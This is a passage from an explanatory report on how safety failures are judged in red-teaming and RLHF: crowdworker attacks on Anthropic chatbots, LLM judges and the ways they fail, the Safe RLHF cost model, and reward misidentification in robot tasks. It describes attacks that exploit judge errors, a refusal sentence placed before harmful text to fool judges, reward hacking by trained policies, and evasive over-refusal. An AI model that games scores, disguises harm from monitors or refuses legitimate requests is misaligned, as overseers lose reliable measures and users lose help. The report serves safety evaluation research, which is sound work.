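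SAGE's hard test forbids leaving the road and hitting background vehicles, both of which real drivers sometimes do. SAGE treats acceleration and turning speed as matters of degree, although no car can reach motorway speed in a tenth of a second. For a safety test, it would make more sense to put physical limits in the hard test and use a score for bad driving. Human judgments are most useful for that score because they can cover behaviour that is physically possible but that no driver would show.

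Even a well-chosen hard test can wrongly reject real driving. Nie and colleagues began with 500 recorded scenes and removed 130 because the recorded path of the car chosen as the adversary was too short or already crossed a map boundary. Real cars drove the paths that crossed a boundary, so the map, the recorded position or the assumed size of the car was probably slightly off. A tester can estimate the rate of wrong rejections before generating any scenarios by running the test on recorded drives and counting how many it rejects.

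## Chatbot red teaming: ranking replies by harm

Chatbot testers also have to decide which results count as failures. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a language model give harmful replies, and harm is as hard to define in rules as blame or realism. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, had people compare replies and trained a reward model on their choices. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) used this single reward model to filter one chatbot's replies, train other chatbots and measure how harmful all of them were. Their chatbots are long out of date, but anyone who uses one score for all three purposes will face the same problems.

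### Choosing the more harmful of two replies

The attackers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States, told to "make the AI behave badly". Each attack was a conversation with one of several chatbots, usually lasting one to four turns, and the workers did not know which chatbot they had. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

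Showing two replies gave workers twice as many chances to catch a bad one, and every choice produced a pairwise preference. Ganguli and colleagues considered "harmful" complex and subjective, and left workers to judge it without a definition. Anthropic published harm comparisons of this kind in its Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of that dataset, reports quality problems and a failure to work out what harmlessness means.

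The reward model's training pairs came from attacks on a single chatbot, which is why that chatbot accounts for 17,739 of the study's 38,961 attacks. A higher score means a less harmful reply. The model also learned from separate comparisons of helpfulness, because a chatbot can avoid harm by refusing to help. The paper's "harmlessness" score therefore combines harmlessness and helpfulness, whereas Safe RLHF scores them separately.

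Workers kept picking the worse reply, so the conversations tended to deteriorate. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) chose this design to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but warn in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

### Four kinds of chatbot

Ganguli and colleagues tested four kinds of chatbot, each in three sizes: 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

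| System | Safety measure | Attacks, all sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None; the prompt contains one example conversation | 5,152 |
| Prompted | The prompt contains 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 |
| Rejection sampling | The reward model filters the prompted chatbot's replies | 3,981 |
| Reinforcement learning | Training raises the reward model's score | 7,871 |

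Rejection sampling is a form of best-of-N sampling. At each turn, the prompted chatbot wrote 16 replies, the reward model ranked them, and the worker saw the two it ranked least harmful. The worker therefore saw two replies even if all 16 were harmful.

In rejection sampling, the filter is part of the tested system and is meant to keep harmless replies. A false accept is therefore a harmful reply that reaches the worker, who can see it. A false reject is a harmless and perhaps useful reply among the 14 that nobody sees, so these errors make the chatbot less useful. In the road test, by contrast, a false reject hides a real fault from the engineer.

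### Two measures of success

Ganguli and colleagues measured each attack by both the worker's own rating and the reward model's score. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the lowest score was used for the whole conversation. The minimum suits harm better than the average used in TrafficRLHF, because three harmless replies do not make up for one that gives bomb instructions. However, it tends to give longer conversations lower scores, since each extra reply is another chance of a low score. Ganguli and colleagues report that using the mean instead made no significant difference to their results.

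| Comparison | Workers' ratings | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and prompted chatbots | No discernible difference | Little difference |
| Hardest system to attack | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling, level with reinforcement learning at the largest size |
| Effect of size on chatbots trained by reinforcement learning | No clear trend | Larger ones harder to attack |

The last row matters most because the paper's abstract presents the growing resistance of these chatbots as a main finding. The only support for that finding is the reward model's score, which the chatbots were trained to raise. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that good scores are expected "by design".

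Larger chatbots may still have become safer in a way the workers' ratings missed. Workers might, for example, have judged their success relative to how hard the chatbot was to provoke. But each size faced more than 2,000 attacks, so random differences between ratings should mostly have averaged out, and a large improvement should have been visible. Or larger chatbots may have been better at earning a high score without being much less harmful. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

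None of the systems was safe, even as measured by the score. Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning both raised the average score, but many conversations still scored very low.

### Why the filter's own score cannot check the filter

If a reply's score is the sum of its true harmlessness and an unrelated error, both normally distributed with equal variance, the two highest of 16 scores lie on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Only half of that gain is in harmlessness, because the filter selects for favourable errors as strongly as for harmless replies. If the score were entirely error, filtering would still raise it by 1.5 standard deviations, but the selected replies would be no safer on average than the rest.

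A tester who measures the result with the same reward model counts the whole gain as an improvement, including any part that comes from the model's errors. The workers' ratings avoid this problem because the workers never saw the scores, and the filter was not selecting for replies that they would misjudge. Rejection sampling was also the hardest system to attack by the workers' ratings, which is much better evidence that the filter worked than its high score from the reward model.

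Conversations that workers rated as more successful attacks had lower harmlessness scores on average, but scores varied widely among conversations with the same rating. Ganguli and colleagues therefore reported both measures.

Bai, Jones and colleagues tried a check that needs no new ratings. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained chatbots to raise the score from one model, and tracked the score from the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. This check reveals errors specific to one half of the data, but not mistakes that workers made throughout, which both models would learn, or harms that neither model detects.

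### Safe because it avoids the question

Ganguli and colleagues believe that models using rejection sampling were hard to attack partly because their replies tended to be evasive. They formed this impression by reading conversations and give no figure for how often the replies were evasive.

The selection step makes such an effect likely. Suppose one in five of the unfiltered chatbot's replies is evasive, and the reward model ranks evasive replies as the least harmful. A worker would then see two evasive replies 4 percent of the time without the filter and 86 percent of the time with it, because the filter selects two evasive replies whenever at least two of the 16 are evasive.

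Neither measure of success captures this problem. A reply that dodges the question can earn a good harmlessness score, and the worker rates the attack as a failure. A chatbot that answered every message with "I can't discuss that" would do very well in this test. To detect the problem, a tester would also have to ask ordinary questions and count how many get a useful answer.

Bai, Jones and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on comparisons of harm did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply, which means they tended to prefer the less helpful one. Training on comparisons of both harm and helpfulness reduced the conflict between the two goals, especially in larger models. Ganguli and colleagues filtered replies with a reward model trained on both and still noticed evasive ones.

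### How well people agreed about harm

The workers' ratings are independent of the reward model, but they have problems of their own. To find out how subjective they were, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations again. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P_o is how often raters agree, and P_e is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the attacker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55. If 35 percent of attacks count as successes, roughly the share the workers reported, a kappa of 0.49 means two raters agree about 77 percent of the time.

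The reviewers saw conversations with the largest prompted chatbot and the largest one trained by reinforcement learning, but none with the filtered chatbot, so the only human evidence about the filter comes from the people who attacked it.

About 50 workers produced some 80 percent of the attacks, and some used templates, such as asking for an insult for one group after another, each starting with a different letter. To check whether differences between workers could explain the main results, Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for each worker's average success, the harmfulness of the stated plan and the recruitment platform. The results held, but the adjustment cannot add the attacks that other people would have tried. If the training comparisons were similarly concentrated, the score mostly reflects what those 50 people considered harmful.

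The workers lacked the knowledge to judge some harms. A person without training in chemistry, for example, cannot tell whether instructions for making a drug would work. The data also contain no attacks that ask for malicious code. Anthropic's own staff found that asking a chatbot to play a malevolent character often produced harmful replies, but the published data do not include this type of attack. A reward model trained on such comparisons has little basis for scoring these harms.

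### How testers score conversations now

By December 2022, Anthropic was already using feedback from a language model to train for harmlessness, with human comparisons as a baseline (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). Testers have also moved away from pairwise reward models. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers collected in June 2025. Trained classifiers scored replies in 39 papers, LLM judges (language models working from a written prompt) in 35, lists of refusal phrases in 14 and people in 13. Many papers combined methods. The review does not list pairwise reward models among the methods used.

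The missing threshold is probably one reason. Sixty-six of the 76 papers report an attack success rate, which requires a yes or no for each attempt. A classifier or judge gives a verdict on each reply, although someone still has to choose the criteria. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

Anthropic's newer testing tools also use LLM judges. In Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), one language model stages conversations designed to bring out a behaviour, such as sabotage, and another rates each conversation from 1 to 10. Conversations rated 7 or higher count as showing the behaviour. Petri, a related tool for broader searches, also has a judge model. The UK government's AI Security Institute has used Petri, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026).

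The choice of threshold can greatly change the attack success rate. Wan and colleagues applied two thresholds to the same ratings on a five-point scale. The rate was 4.6 percent when ratings of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3 percent when only the maximum rating did.

### Agreement with human raters

Wan and colleagues also ran eight scoring methods on the same 1,040 replies from two older language models. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the replies as successful attacks. The table shows six of the eight methods.

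| Method | Kappa with the human labels | Successful attacks missed, of 48 | Other replies wrongly counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, yes or no, with written criteria | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |
| Llama Guard 3, a classifier | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| List of refusal phrases | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale, no criteria | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation, a classifier | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |

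Raw agreement would be misleading here, because a method that never counted an attack as successful would agree with the human labels 95 percent of the time. The judge with the highest kappa agreed 98 percent of the time but missed nearly one in five successful attacks. Llama Guard 3 may be the better first filter for a claim that a chatbot is safe, because it missed only three successful attacks and people could check the 65 replies it flagged.

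The errors also affected which chatbot looked safer. By the human labels, the attack succeeded at similar rates against Llama 2 and Llama 3, 4.2 and 5.0 percent. The HarmBench classifier's labels gave rates of 4.4 and 1.9 percent, largely because it missed fake news and fake reviews from Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation's labels gave 3.5 and 7.7 percent, mostly because it flagged Llama 3 refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

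These figures depend on one person's labels and on GPT-4o, a judge model from 2024. More recent tests give mixed results. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, an LLM judge with written criteria agreed with six human raters 86.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.71), nearly as often as the raters agreed with one another (88.9 percent, kappa 0.76). In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which covers mental-health conversations, agreement with two experts was similar, at 78 to 87 percent, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39 because chance alone would have produced agreement in about two-thirds of cases or more.

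Gupta and colleagues tested 11 models as judges for Bloom by comparing the models' ratings of 40 conversations with their own. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably helped both.

When a judge and a person disagree, the judge is not always wrong. In one check in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the two agreed on only 7 of 10 conversations. Any change to a file counted under the written criteria, but the person had ignored changes that seemed immaterial. Human judgment is not an obvious gold standard. Most practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) trusted it more than automated scoring, but the field has no standards for choosing raters.

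### Judges under attack

A judge that agrees well with people on ordinary replies may agree with them less once an attack selects replies by a judge's score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 22 percent of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time. They would do better on ordinary replies, which include the easily judged refusals that flagging had filtered out. But flagged replies are the ones counted as successes in an attack success rate.

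One of the attacks in that study tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply that a judge scores as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after correction for the judge's false accepts. Choosing the highest score favors scoring errors that make the chatbot look more dangerous, whereas Ganguli's filter favored errors that made it look safer. Training an attacker model on such scores similarly rewards it for finding these errors. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes an attacker model that was rewarded using moderation classifiers and rules written for each target, with a bonus for new kinds of attack.

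Judges can also miss harm that a reply disguises. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested a trained classifier and three LLM judges on 596 replies with human labels. The classifier found 97 percent of the harmful replies, while the LLM judges found 6 to 65 percent. Adding a single refusal sentence before the unchanged harmful text changed the LLM judges' verdicts in 39 to 88 percent of cases. A chatbot that opens with a refusal and then complies could look much safer than it is.

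Using several judges does not necessarily help. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes almost unanimous about a type of request and still wrong. Newer judges do not always agree. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) had GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3 rate 160 conversations for compliance with harmful requests. Their agreement was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for graded ratings.

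Some judges refuse to give a rating. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 test conversations, most of them about cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. Both models were rating the tester's side of the conversation, not the chatbot's replies. If a judge of harm refused in the same pattern, most of the missing ratings would be on the most dangerous subjects, and a tester who dropped those conversations would understate the risk.

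## Safe RLHF: fixing the line between acceptable and harmful

The reward model that Ganguli and colleagues trained could be used to pick the least harmful of 16 replies, but not to judge whether that reply was acceptable, because comparisons alone don't set a threshold. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Safe RLHF*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a chatbot with a reward model.) They asked annotators to choose the more harmful of two replies and also to say whether each was harmful at all. They then trained a network, called the cost model, on both kinds of answer, so that harmful replies should score above zero and harmless ones below it.

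### Two questions about harm

Annotators first checked each reply against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime and animal abuse. A reply counted as harmless only if it posed no risk in any of them. Annotators then compared pairs of replies to the same prompt, once for harm and once for helpfulness. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A refusal is the less harmful reply and a detailed answer is the more helpful one. If annotators were asked only which reply was better, they would have to weigh harm against helpfulness.

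The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. For a pair in which annotators found reply A more harmful than reply B, the cost model's loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma(C_A - C_B) - \log\sigma(s_A C_A) - \log\sigma(s_B C_B)$$

Here C is a reply's cost, σ is the logistic function, and s is +1 for a reply labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other two are the loss of an ordinary yes-or-no classifier. Dai and colleagues describe these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary reply exactly on the border, whose cost is zero. A harmful reply should have a higher cost than the imaginary one, and a harmless reply should have a lower cost.

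Suppose the model gives A a cost of 2.0 and B a cost of 0.5, and annotators labelled A harmful and B harmless. The table shows what happens to the loss if we subtract the same amount from both costs.

| Amount subtracted | Cost of A | Cost of B | Loss from the comparison | Loss from the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
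| 2 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0.20 | 0.89 |

The comparison fits equally well in every row, but the labels fit best when zero lies halfway between the two replies' costs. Fixing zero takes many replies, some labelled harmful and some acceptable, rather than one pair. If annotators had labelled both replies in this pair harmful, the loss would keep falling as both costs rose.

Comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined in the scores for each prompt. The labels also fix this constant, because they put the border between acceptable and harmful at zero for every prompt. A single threshold can therefore cover questions about drugs and ones about burglary, at least if the training data include both.

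A cost of zero means the model assigns equal probability to the two labels. A tester who worries about missing harmful replies can choose a lower threshold, such as −2, where the model gives a 12 percent chance of a harmful label. These probabilities are only rough, because the same costs must also fit the comparisons. If two replies have a 95 and a 99 percent chance of a harmful label, their costs should be 2.9 and 4.6. The model must then predict that 84 percent of annotators would find the second more harmful, but annotators may split quite differently.

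### How well the cost model learned order and border

The project started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot from 2023 that gave harmful replies to about half of the test prompts. In each of three rounds, the current chatbot wrote three to six replies per prompt, annotators labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models and then a new chatbot. The pair counts in the table come from the 2024 conference version by Dai and colleagues. The share of harmful replies is calculated from those counts, and the last two columns give the cost model's accuracy on test data.

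| Round | Pairs with two harmless replies | One harmful | Two harmful | Harmful replies (%) | Order correct (%) | Label correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,811 | 4,837 | 13,687 | 51 | 74.47 | 95.62 |
| 2 | 18,786 | 5,398 | 6,339 | 30 | 76.07 | 84.54 |
| 3 | 27,639 | 3,688 | 1,973 | 11 | 74.17 | 85.88 |

Accuracy on the labels fell by about ten points after the first round, probably because training had removed many of the obviously harmful replies and the rest were harder to classify.

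The third-round figure is also less impressive than it looks. If the test data contained the same share of harmful replies as the pairs in the table, a program that called every reply harmless would have been right about 89 percent of the time. Overall accuracy also combines two kinds of error, missed harmful replies and harmless replies wrongly flagged, and a filter's user needs the rate of each.

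Accuracy at ranking the two replies in a pair by harm stayed at about 75 percent. By the third round, both replies were harmless in 83 percent of the pairs, so people usually had to decide which of two harmless replies was more harmful. People may have little basis for that choice.

### Training under a limit

Dai and colleagues wanted the most helpful chatbot whose every reply had a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee something about every possible reply, so they limited the average cost instead:

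$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

R is the helpfulness score, 𝔼 is the average over prompts and replies, and d makes the limit stricter. The slides for *Safe RLHF* (2024) describe d as a way to overshoot the constraint. In the first round, d was 0. In the other two it was 3, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

During training, the chatbot earns R − λC, divided by 1 + λ to keep the scale steady. The multiplier λ acts as a price on harm, and it changes as training goes on:

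$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]+d)$$

The constant α sets how fast λ changes and was 0.04 in the later rounds. If λ is 1 and the average cost is −1, the chatbot is over the limit by 2, and λ rises to 1.08. If the average cost is −5, λ falls to 0.92, and helpfulness counts for relatively more. Training then gives a chatbot that already meets the limit less incentive to become evasive. Ganguli and colleagues noticed evasiveness in their own chatbot.

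The researchers also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, but GPT-4, the language model they used as a judge, preferred the chatbots trained with the adjustable multiplier. When they replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only on the yes-or-no labels, harmlessness improved much less. AED left open whether a classifier could replace a model trained on pairs. In Safe RLHF the pairs helped, perhaps because they indicate which of two harmful replies is less bad, so the chatbot can improve before its replies become acceptable. AED's pairs would not add this information, since they never match two crashes from the same group.

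### From 53 percent harmful to 2 percent

On the evaluation prompts, the share of replies that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08 percent for Alpaca to 2.45 percent for the final chatbot. The training data roughly show the steps in between, because the replies in each round came from the previous round's chatbot. In these data, 51 percent of Alpaca's replies were harmful, compared with 30 percent of the first new chatbot's and 11 percent of the second's. The prompts changed from round to round, so these figures are not strictly comparable with each other or with the final 2.45 percent.

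People also compared the chatbots' replies. On the usual Elo scale, their judgments imply that the final chatbot would beat Alpaca about 80 percent of the time on harmlessness and 89 percent on helpfulness, so it did not become safe merely by refusing requests.

People rather than the cost model judged the replies, but they used the same 14 categories as in training, so harm outside those categories would go uncounted. The tests also covered only single replies, not longer conversations. Some of the evaluation prompts came from red teaming, but the researchers had written those to attack the chatbots from earlier rounds. Attacks designed for the final chatbot would probably have produced harmful replies more often.

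### Why an average can hide severe harm

Suppose the limit on average cost is −3, and a chatbot gives 93 replies with a cost of −4 and 7 with a cost of 10. The average is −3.02, so the chatbot meets the limit although 7 percent of its replies are clearly harmful. If it lowers the cost of its harmless replies to −5, perhaps by adding warnings, it can give 13 harmful replies in 100 and still meet the limit.

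Harmfulness lowers a reply's score in training. But a harmful reply still scores higher than a safer one if its extra helpfulness outweighs λ times its extra cost.

The cost reflects how likely annotators are to label a reply harmful, not how much damage the reply could do. A cost of 10 means they would almost certainly label it harmful, which could be true of both a crude insult and working instructions for a bomb. Annotators compared only replies to the same prompt, so they would rarely have had to say which of those was worse. A set of replies with a low average cost, or even a low share of harmful replies, could therefore include a few that are extremely dangerous. A tester can guard against this by limiting the share of replies above the threshold and having people judge the severity of the highest-scoring ones.

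Later work has focused on guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training to meet the harmlessness constraints, including those run only to collect feedback. A guarantee about a learned cost does not cover replies that the cost model scores wrongly.

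### Safety inferred from a crowd

Safe RLHF depends on annotators who judge harm separately from everything else. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, tried to learn safety from ordinary preferences, with no separate safety labels. If people want different things but all avoid the same dangers, their preferences have safety in common.

They prove that this works under the strong assumption that every user dislikes unsafe steps so much that no difference in goals can outweigh one. A Bradley-Terry model trained on unlimited data from all the users together then ranks every safe episode above every unsafe one. However, the model may also learn the majority's goal. In one test, most of the simulated users wanted an agent to stay still instead of running, and supplied ten times as much data as the others. The reward model then overrated standing still, which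 would harm an agent whose new task was to run.

Lin and Brown therefore infer from the answers what kinds of user there are and learn policies that suit each kind, rather than adding the learned score to the new task's reward. A second policy then chooses among these policies at every step to complete the new task. Since all the learned policies avoid the shared dangers, combining them should usually be safe too.

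The experiments used six simulated control tasks, in which agents had to reach a target or move at a certain speed while avoiding forbidden areas or staying under a speed limit. The preferences came from known reward functions, not from people. The table shows averages over the six tasks, with unsafe outcomes relative to an agent that ignores safety and task reward relative to the oracle, which has access to the true safety rule. VPL and CPL are two ways of learning the policies.

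| Method | Information about safety | Unsafe outcomes | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | None | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| Equal mix of task reward and crowd score | Mixed preferences | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Lin and Brown, VPL | Mixed preferences | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Lin and Brown, CPL | Mixed preferences | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Separate safety score | Preferences about safety alone | 0.01 | 1.04 |
| Oracle | True safety rule | 0.01 | 1.00 |

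On average, both versions removed nearly all unsafe behaviour. The paper's text reports a range of 0.01 to 0.02, which is slightly better than the results in its table. On the hardest task, reaching a target, the figures were 0.166 for VPL and 0.069 for CPL.

The separate safety score did best of the learned methods. Like Safe RLHF, it uses preferences about safety alone, but it lacks Safe RLHF's yes-or-no labels and limit on cost. So asking people about safety separately seems better when a developer can do it. The crowd method is more useful for old preference data that nobody can label again.

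Its main weakness is the assumption that all users agree about what is unsafe. When the researchers flipped some preferences at random, unsafe outcomes increased but task performance hardly changed, so a developer who watched only task performance would not notice the increase. The method is also of little use to testers as a filter, because it does not classify individual episodes as safe or unsafe.

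### Preferences with reasons

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) asked real people for preferences and the reasons behind them. The task was to drive a car around a simulated track without touching the grass. A harder version added potholes and other cars. To keep the agent from making dangerous mistakes while it learned, the researchers first trained a network to imitate the game from 600 recorded drives. A person then drove in this imitation for about five minutes and compared short clips of the driving.

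For each pair, the person first said whether each clip was safe. If only one was safe, the program recorded it as preferred and set μ, the label in the Bradley-Terry loss, to 1. If both were safe, the person chose the better clip, and the program set μ to 0.75. Two unsafe clips counted as a tie.

With these labels, the reward model learns a larger score gap between a safe clip and an unsafe one than between a fast clip and a slow one. A label of 0.75 fits best when the scores differ by about 1.1, whereas a label of 1 fits better the more they differ.

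Unlike Safe RLHF, this does not fix a threshold, because the yes-or-no answers affect only the labels on pairs. To get a filter, a tester would have to add terms like those in the cost model's loss, or use the answers to set a threshold after training. Treating two unsafe clips as equal also loses information, since the model never learns that briefly touching the grass is better than staying on it.

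The comparison methods included the same system without the safety questions and an older method, ReQueST, in which people label single moments as good, neutral or unsafe. After 500 pairs, the car trained with safety questions spent significantly less time on the grass than the cars trained on plain preferences (p = 0.004 without ties, p = 0.02 with them). It also drove more slowly and covered less of the track than the car trained on preferences with ties. When a second person labelled the pairs, the car never touched the grass in its test drives and scored 2,086 points. An agent trained on the true reward scored about 2,800, but it had spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. The tests compare ten drives by one selected model per method, so they do not measure how much results vary between training runs.

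On the harder track, the person named the most serious problem in a pair, such as hitting another car. Giving safety reasons more weight than other reasons reduced collisions with other cars, but the car touched the grass and potholes more often than with equal weights. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that the ordinary preferences also carried information about safety, because people disliked clips in which the car headed for an obstacle but had not yet reached it. Such a short clip would count as safe under a yes-or-no label.

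### The price of yes-or-no labels

In the driving study, the extra questions added little time. A preference took 7.09 seconds on average, or 7.36 seconds when the person could call a tie. Adding the safety questions raised the average to 7.88 seconds, or 9.07 seconds with three kinds of hazard. Seeing a car on the grass is easier than checking a chatbot's reply for 14 kinds of harm, so the safety questions probably add more time for chatbots. Dai and colleagues give no times, but only 70 of about 200 candidates passed their test for annotators, which required 90 percent agreement with the researchers' answers.

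A more serious concern is that people may agree on which of two responses is more harmful but disagree on where harm begins. If one annotator considers any insult harmful and another only threats, they can still rank every pair the same way. The cost model would then place zero somewhere between their two thresholds.

In the driving study, the overall figures suggest the opposite. Two people disagreed on about 2 percent of the pairs with at least one unsafe clip, and on 23 percent of the pairs with two safe clips. But these figures leave out the 210 of 600 pairs that one or both people skipped, often because the case was ambiguous or the imitation had produced a faulty image. The second person also tended to accept clips of driving near the edge of the road that the first had called unsafe or skipped, and the car trained on the second person's answers drove closer to the edge.

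Dai and colleagues report that annotators of chatbot responses agreed 66.53 percent of the time on safety and 69.00 percent on helpfulness, compared with 61.65 percent when a single question covered both. They do not say whether the safety figure refers to ranking two responses by harm or to labeling each one harmful or harmless, but ranking seems more likely. If annotators make independent errors equally often, 66.53 percent agreement on a two-way choice means that each is right about 79 percent of the time, and even a perfect model could match their answers no more often than that. The cost model's ranking accuracy, about 75 percent, is just below this ceiling. Its first-round accuracy on the labels, 95.62 percent, is far above the ceiling, so annotators probably agreed on the labels much more than 66.53 percent of the time, unless quality checks had already removed most of the errors.

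Overall agreement can be high despite disagreement about borderline replies, because most replies are obviously harmful or obviously harmless. The few borderline replies largely determine where zero, the line between acceptable and harmful, falls.

Mistakes in safety labels can also do more damage than mistakes in preferences. Kazantzidis and colleagues changed 60 percent of the answers on pairs with two safe clips, and the car still stayed almost entirely off the grass. When they changed answers on pairs with an unsafe clip, the car performed fairly well with up to 10 percent errors but failed above 15 percent. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do better to have several people check the safety labels than to collect more preferences between safe examples.

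## Reward models that pass their tests and still mislead

A reward model trained on accurate labels can still be unsound. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used error-free labels to train reward models that ordered 93 to 98 percent of held-out pairs correctly. In two of their three main tasks, robots trained on these models' scores still failed at least nine times out of ten.

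### High accuracy and failed tasks

All three tasks were simulations. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot has to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it has to scratch a spot on a person's arm. The episodes came from a competent policy that took random actions at rates ranging from 0% to 100%. A program compared all possible pairs of 324 episodes using the true reward, which gave 52,326 training pairs. Another 60 episodes supplied 1,770 test pairs.

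Tien and colleagues then trained one set of policies on the learned score and another on the true reward. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Task | Held-out accuracy (%) | Success, trained on learned score (%) | Success, trained on true reward (%) | Learned score of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 | 277.2 and 124.0 |
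| Itch Scratching | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column rules out poor training as the main cause. In every task, the reward model scored the worse policy higher, so optimising that score better would not have led to the good policy.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Speed had a weak positive correlation with reward in the training episodes, and the reward model had learned a small positive weight on it. At ordinary speeds, this weight hardly affected how two episodes ranked. But the spinning arm moved far faster than anything in the training data, so it received a very large score.

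The Feeding robot failed because almost every training episode showed the spoon approaching from the front. Tien and colleagues found that the network had learned to reward moving the spoon backwards, towards the face, instead of reducing its distance from the mouth. Moving backwards brings the spoon closer only until it reaches the mouth, but the robot earned more reward by continuing until the spoon was behind the person's head.

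More comparisons helped in Feeding, where success rose from 5.7 percent with 780 pairs to 60.3 percent with 52,326, but in Reacher success never exceeded 10 percent. The extra Reacher pairs came from the same kinds of episode as the earlier ones, so they contained little evidence about fast spinning. Some reward models with 99.5 percent validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5 percent.

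Missing information can cause the same failure. In a separate Feeding comparison, success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent when the reward model received no information about the food. The policy itself did not need this information, since a policy trained on the true reward reached 99.0 percent without it. A blame model that receives the cars' positions but not the tested car's braking ability might have a similar problem.

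The learned score did better on HalfCheetah, a simpler task in which a two-legged robot has to run forwards. With 7,140 pairs or more, it roughly agreed with the true reward, which depends mainly on forward speed, and the network received that speed as an input. Blame for a crash depends on several events and their order, so assigning it is probably closer to the harder tasks.

### Training a new policy on a finished reward model

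Developers often train a reward model and a policy together, and take the policy's success as evidence that the reward model is good. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption by freezing finished reward models and training new policies on them from scratch.

One experiment used a version of HalfCheetah with 2,000 comparisons, which a program supplied in 50 rounds. While the comparisons came in, the original policy trained for a total of 1 million steps in one setting and 8 million in another. Each setting had ten reward models, and each reward model was used to train five new policies. The longer training made the original policies better but the new ones worse.

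McKinney and colleagues suggest that this happened because the original policy became good early in the longer runs, so most of the compared clips showed good running and few showed the stages between flailing and running. A new policy starts by flailing, where the reward model's scores are mostly extrapolation. The original policy had passed through that stage while the reward model was still changing. In the 2017 *Pong* experiment, by contrast, the comparisons stopped too early and covered only poor play.

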